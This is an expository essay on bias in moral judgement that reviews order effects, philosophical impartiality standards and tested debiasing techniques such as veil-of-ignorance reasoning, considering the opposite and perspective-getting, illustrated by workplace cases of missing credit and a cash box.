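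When people compare wrongs, the order in which they judge them also matters. *Reluctance to Downplay* (Geiser, Silver and Small, 2025) reports seven experiments with 6,075 Americans. In the first, 1,168 people read about two men accused of sexual misconduct. More than 80 women had accused the film producer Harvey Weinstein of violent sexual assault, and five women had accused the comedian Louis CK of milder misconduct. Participants rated how much punishment each man deserved, from 0 (no punishment) to 10 (the death penalty). The researchers did not tell them how many cases they would judge.

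| Average punishment | Louis CK's case first | Weinstein's case first |
|---|---|---|
| Louis CK | 4.92 | 5.49 |
| Harvey Weinstein | 7.85 | 7.57 |
| Difference | 2.93 | 2.09 |

Participants who started with the worse case distinguished less between the two men. Of this group, 17% gave both men the same punishment, compared with 6% of those who started with Louis CK. They were also more likely to want Louis CK banned from the entertainment industry (70%, compared with 64%). The order of the cases doesn't change what either man did, so it should not have affected participants' judgments.

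Weinstein received a slightly heavier punishment when he was judged after Louis CK. A reluctance to move far from one's first answer would have made it lighter, so it can't explain the whole pattern. Geiser and colleagues suggest that people don't want to seem to excuse wrongdoing. Calling one wrong less bad than another can sound like saying that it isn't very bad, while calling it worse carries no such risk. In line with this, the asymmetry was larger for wrongs that seemed especially important to condemn, and for judgements that reflected more on the judge's own character. The fear also seems realistic, because observers showed a similar pattern when they judged other people's moral character.

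Someone who has just dealt with a colleague who faked the sales figures may therefore be too hard on the presenter who left out a name. Judging the lesser wrong first should help, but that order also raised Weinstein's punishment slightly. A panel could therefore have half its members start with one case and half with the other, so that neither person's penalty depends on which case came first.

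## Judging from another point of view

A colleague who was at a board meeting already knows who presented, and the presenter's friends can't forget their friendship when they judge what the presenter did. But they can all try to judge it from another person's point of view. Philosophers have recommended this for nearly three centuries, and psychologists have since tested several practical versions.

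### Four philosophical standards

*X-Phi and Impartiality Thought Experiments* (Paulo and Pölzler, 2020) groups David Hume's and Adam Smith's proposals with others meant to stop us favouring ourselves or the people we love. Each proposal removes a different element from the judgement.

Hume observed in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that our feelings about people depend on how near they are and what they do for us. We may feel more affection for a diligent servant than for Marcus Brutus, whom we know only from history books, but we don't conclude that the servant is the better man. Hume thought we correct for this by taking a *general point of view*, in which we ignore our own position and consider how someone's character affects the people around them. This lets us respect an enemy's good qualities even when they harm us. Hume admitted that our feelings don't always change to match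 the corrected judgment. Similarly, the Polish participants who expected an interview still liked the actress but seemed to give that liking less weight.

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith imagined an *impartial spectator*, a well-informed bystander with no stake in the matter. He used the spectator mainly to judge his own conduct, dividing himself into the person who acted and the person who judges. The spectator has feelings, and imagines being in the place of both the person who acted and the person who suffered, but lacks the extra concern we have for ourselves. Smith illustrates this concern with a man who would lie awake if he were going to lose his little finger tomorrow, but would sleep soundly after hearing that an earthquake had swallowed China.

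Roderick Firth's *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952) describes an *ideal observer* who knows every non-moral fact, can imagine all of them vividly, and has no love, hatred or interest directed at anyone in particular. Firth proposed this as an account of what moral words mean, but nobody could use it as a procedure for making moral judgments.

John Rawls's *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951) proposes testing moral principles against people's considered judgements, and it gives a rule for which judgements to trust that doesn't require an imaginary judge. Rawls excluded judgements made by anyone who had reason to fear the consequences of the verdict or stood to gain from it, so nobody has to estimate how far fear or gain shifted them. In the cash box case, a treasurer who would lose a friend by finding her guilty should hand the case to someone else. But a judge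 with nothing to gain or fear can still dislike the accused, and Hume's and Smith's standards correct for that dislike better.

An imaginary spectator is easy to misuse, because we decide what the spectator thinks. Someone who wants to excuse a friend can imagine a kindly bystander who approves. Smith knew that people readily deceive themselves, and he blamed this for half the disorders of human life.

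### What a detached judge can miss

Some philosophers object that stepping back can make a judgement worse. In *The Idea of Perfection* (1964), Iris Murdoch describes a mother-in-law who finds her son's wife common and childish, though she always treats her politely. The older woman suspects that she herself is snobbish and jealous, and decides to look again. She corrects her bias by thinking about the younger woman more closely, with patience and affection, and comes to see her as refreshingly simple and youthful.

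A detached observer might never have noticed these qualities, just as a stranger may see arrogance in a colleague's silence where a friend recognises shyness. But people can also see good qualities that aren't there in someone they're fond of. Murdoch concedes that some people would say the mother-in-law was deluding herself, but stipulates that in this example the mother-in-law was moved by love or justice.

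The objection applies more to real detached judges than to Smith's spectator or Firth's observer, who would know whatever a friend knows. In practice, people close to the accused can supply facts for somebody else to weigh. A panel can check and use a statement like "She goes quiet when she's nervous, as she did at her own wedding", but not "You'd understand if you knew her".

### Thinking about yourself in the third person

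When people imagine a police officer asking about a friend's crime, many say they would lie. In two of their ten studies, Weidman and colleagues had some participants think about this dilemma using their own names instead of "I" and "me". A participant called Laura would ask herself what Laura should tell the officer.

Sowden's article for SPSP reports that judging from another point of view made people more willing to tell the truth about a friend's serious wrongdoing, and suggests that it helped them reason more objectively. But as Warren notes, participants were only predicting what they would do; no friend's freedom was at stake.

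Ethan Kross, who worked on those studies, had already tried a similar technique on people's own troubles. In *Exploring Solomon's Paradox*, Grossmann and Kross (2014) suggest that people reason more wisely about other people's problems than about their own, like King Solomon, who was famous for his advice but managed his own life badly. In their first experiment, 104 students in relationships imagined either that their own partner had slept with a close friend, or that this had happened to their best friend. They then answered questions about how much more they needed to know, whether they would seek a compromise, and how far they had considered other people's perspectives, and listed ways events might unfold. Those who thought about their friend's problem scored much higher for wise reasoning (*d* = 1.1).

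Two further experiments, one with 120 students and the other with 469 younger and older adults, tested the effect of changing the pronoun. Some participants asked themselves, "Why am I feeling this way?" Others used their own name and asked, "Why is she feeling this way?" The third-person group reasoned more wisely about their own problems. Assuming groups of equal size, the effect calculated from the published statistics is roughly *d* = 0.7 among the students and 0.35 in the larger experiment. The technique helped both age groups, and people in their sixties and seventies reasoned no more wisely than those in their twenties and thirties.

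Grossmann and Kross's data are too imprecise to support their conclusion that thinking in the third person eliminated the gap between reasoning about oneself and about others. When they combined the two experiments, the estimated gap was 0.15, but the margin of error ran from −0.98 to 1.28, so a large gap could have remained.

Their measure of wisdom also fits moral judgement imperfectly. In the student experiment, people scored higher if they agreed that the well-being of a relationship should come before their personal interests, and someone who lies to the police for a partner might fully agree with that.

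The technique seems best suited to cases where the judge has a personal stake, such as a friendship to protect or a betrayal to resent. Laura could ask, "Why does Laura want to let this go?" and find that she is dreading an awkward lunch. But she could also flatter herself by answering that Laura is loyal to her friends, and so reach the verdict she wanted. A better question is what Laura would do if she had never met the presenter. Nobody in these experiments was judging someone they disliked, so it is unclear whether the technique makes people fairer to an enemy.

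### Not knowing who you will be

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own wealth, talents, sex or race. He called this lack of knowledge a *veil of ignorance*. The people behind it are self-interested, but they can't choose principles to favour themselves because they don't know which ones would.

In *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) applied the idea to single decisions in seven experiments with 6,261 people. Participants first said what they would selfishly want if they had an equal chance of being anyone affected, then judged the ordinary version of the case.

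In an experiment on favouritism towards one's own country, Americans chose between a charity that could use $200 to cure two people in India of blindness and one that could use it to cure one American. As Marketplace's *Want to be fair?* (2020) explains, those who did the veil of ignorance exercise imagined a two in three chance of being one of the Indians and a one in three chance of being the American. A selfish person behind the veil should therefore choose the charity in India, because it offers a two in three chance of being cured rather than one in three.

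Participants then chose where the money should really go, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's choice, picked at random. *How to trick your mind into making fair decisions* (Suttie, 2019) reports that people who had done the exercise chose the Indian charity much more often than those who had not. Joshua Greene told Suttie that the exercise "doesn't require any warm fellow feeling for humanity". It should therefore help someone who has to be fair to people they don't care for.

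To check whether any exercise with probabilities would have had this effect, the researchers asked 735 people about a self-driving car that could either hit nine pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger. Some participants imagined fair odds, a 1 in 10 chance of being the passenger. Others imagined a 9 in 10 chance, which took just as much arithmetic but favoured the passenger. Those given the fair odds were more likely to approve of saving the nine. The lopsided odds may have pushed people towards the passenger, so this comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the fair odds. But fair odds also changed people's answers in experiments where the comparison group did no exercise.

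#### The last ventilator

In *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021) tested the method on a question where participants' own ages might sway them. A hospital has one ventilator left. A 65-year-old arrived first, and a 25-year-old moments later. Whoever gets the ventilator will live to 80. Is it acceptable to give it to the younger patient?

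Some participants first imagined that they had a 50% chance of being either patient. If the ventilator went to the older patient, participants would have a 50% chance of living 15 more years, or 7.5 years on average. If it went to the younger patient, they would have a 50% chance of living 55 more years, or 27.5 on average.

| Age of participant | Approved, no exercise | Approved after the exercise |
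|---|---|---|
| 18–30 | 66% | 62% |
| 31–59 | 47% | 61% |
| 60 and over | 33% | 62% |

These figures come from 1,256 people, after the researchers excluded more than 500 who misunderstood part of the task. Only 37 people over 60 who did the exercise remained after these exclusions, so the 62% could plausibly be anything from 46% to 76%. With nobody excluded for misunderstanding, the figure for that group was 55%, still well above the 33% in its comparison group.

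Huang, Bernhard and colleagues conclude that the exercise eliminated self-serving bias among older people. Age did stop predicting the answers, but older people may have opposed the policy because they believe in waiting one's turn, and the exercise would have shifted that belief too. The veil was also incomplete, since 38% of the over-60s still did not want the ventilator to go to the younger patient while imagining that they could be either one, compared with 17% of the youngest group.

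#### What the veil leaves out

When people imagine having equal odds of being anyone affected, and everyone has the same amount to gain or lose, the option that helps the most people always gives them the best odds. The exercise therefore has a moral view built into it. Greene, Huang and Bazerman argue in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good* that their findings support consequentialist ethics, which judges acts by their results. Someone who thinks it wrong to push a man off a footbridge, however many people it saves, will reply that the odds of survival leave out what makes it wrong.

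A greater willingness to sacrifice one person for many is not good evidence of impartiality either. *'Utilitarian' judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* reports four experiments in which people who approved of such sacrifices showed no more concern for the greater good in other contexts than others did. The charity experiment is better evidence, because its participants had to choose between helping their own country and helping a larger number of people.

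Even Rawls wrongly predicted what people would choose without knowing their place in society. He expected them to prefer the arrangement that makes the worst-off as well off as possible. Paulo and Pölzler describe experiments by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer in which groups discussed how to distribute income. Most groups chose the highest average income with a guaranteed minimum, and none chose Rawls's principle. The experiments did not reproduce his conditions exactly, but later ones by other researchers gave the same result.

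Imagining that you might be any of the people involved is useful for deciding who should gain or lose, where a judge's interests or group loyalties could bias the decision. It can't establish what happened, such as which of five keyholders emptied a cash box.

You can also get the verdict you want by choosing whom to include. Suppose the board is choosing between a quiet word with the presenter and a formal complaint. If you imagine an equal chance of being the presenter or the co-author, you might settle for the quiet word. If you then add ten colleagues who could lose credit for their own work if the board is too lenient, your chance of being the presenter falls from 1 in 2 to 1 in 12, and the complaint looks much better. The board should agree on whom to include before anyone works out the odds.

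### Considering the opposite

People who judge evidence unevenly need a different exercise. *Evaluating ‘Pros’ And ‘Cons’* (1998) describes a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper with supporters and opponents of the death penalty. Everyone read two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred serious crime and the other finding that it did not. Each group was more impressed by the study that supported its view, and participants reported that their views had become more extreme.

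In 1984 Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston repeated the experiment with two possible remedies. They told some participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible, like a judge or juror. They told others to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have rated the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. The instruction to be unbiased made little difference, but imagining the opposite result largely removed the bias.

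A second experiment tested how people form impressions of others. Someone who wants to find out whether a stranger is outgoing tends to ask questions such as how the stranger would liven up a party, and even a shy person will sound outgoing when answering. Participants chose more balanced questions when prompted to consider that the stranger might be the opposite type. As before, asking them to be fair helped less.

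Asking people to be fair probably did little because, as in Axt's experiments on good looks, most people think they are fair already. Asking how they would have judged the opposite result gives them something specific to look for. If you would have dismissed a study for having only 40 participants had it contradicted you, you have to explain why 40 is enough when it agrees with you.

People can also do this exercise in writing. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* describes a technique in which people write at least three arguments for the hypothesis they don't believe. In the case of the missing name, someone who thinks the presenter stole the credit would write three reasons to think the omission was an accident, and the presenter's friend would write three reasons to think it was deliberate.

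Results outside the original experiments are more modest. *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* tested whether considering the opposite would correct inflated ratings of a supplier. The technique lowered some ratings by about a third of a standard deviation and left others unchanged. Even the reductions were statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which looks for change only in the predicted direction.

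The technique can also lead people to a moderate judgment that the evidence does not support. Axt and To mention that it may work because people split the difference between two possibilities, or because they become less certain and choose a middling answer. Both help when the first verdict was too extreme, but sometimes the evidence justifies an extreme verdict. In the cash box example, three independent pieces of evidence raised the probability that the stranger was guilty to 94%. If you can think of three innocent explanations, you may feel that the probability must be closer to 50%, although thinking of an explanation is not evidence that it is true.

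Considering the opposite works best against uneven standards of proof, such as believing a rumour about an enemy but demanding documents before believing one about a friend. People misuse it when they apply it only to unwelcome evidence. We readily ask what else could explain a witness's story against a friend, but it is harder to ask whether we would still believe a character witness who praises her if that witness had criticised her instead.

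### Imagining another person's view, or asking for it

Putting yourself in someone's shoes may be the oldest advice for judging them fairly. Psychologists call this *perspective-taking*, and most people expect it to work. In *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), Eyal, Steffel and Epley told 336 people about tests of how well people understand others. About 68% predicted that participants who tried to adopt the other person's perspective would score higher.

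In 25 experiments by Eyal and colleagues, participants tried to read emotions from faces and postures, tell real smiles from fake ones, spot lies, or predict what their spouse would like to do. Taking the other person's perspective did not consistently make them more accurate. If anything, it made them slightly less accurate, and sometimes more confident.

Trying to take another person's point of view made people rely less on their own. But reducing this bias doesn't guarantee a better answer, because what people rely on instead may be no more accurate. If you and your husband both love hiking, you will predict his choice correctly by assuming he wants what you want, whereas trying to think as he would may convince you that he'd prefer the cinema.

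Perspective-taking has other benefits. Eyal and colleagues cite experiments in which it reduced prejudice and reliance on stereotypes, and some in which it helped negotiators cooperate. In competitive negotiations, however, people who took their opponent's perspective overestimated how selfish the opponent would be. Epley, in *Be Mindwise*, warns that it can drive the two sides of a conflict further apart. This makes sense if people imagine the other person's view using what they already believe about that person. Someone who thinks a colleague is a schemer would then imagine a schemer's motives and plans when taking the colleague's perspective.

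In a final experiment, Eyal and colleagues found that people did become more accurate when they learned the other person's views through conversation. They call this getting perspective instead of taking it. A later review, *Through a looking glass, darkly*, concludes that asking is the most widely effective method, and that people seem largely unable to tell when their method works.

Asking is less reliable when the person has been accused of something. A husband has little reason to lie about whether he likes hiking, but a presenter who left out a co-author's name on purpose has a strong reason to say it was an accident. We can still check some answers. If the presenter says the co-author asked to stay anonymous, we can ask the co-author. Asking also protects people we dislike, because they might have an explanation we would never have thought of.

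Imagining someone's perspective still helps us notice that they may not know what we know, such as how the firm credits people, but finding out whether they did know requires asking them.

Both methods can favour whoever gets the attention. If you imagine only how nervous your friend was before the talk, or hear only her account of it, you will come away with excuses for her. Her co-author sat through applause for work now credited to someone else, and a fair judge will also ask for the co-author's perspective before deciding what to do about your friend.
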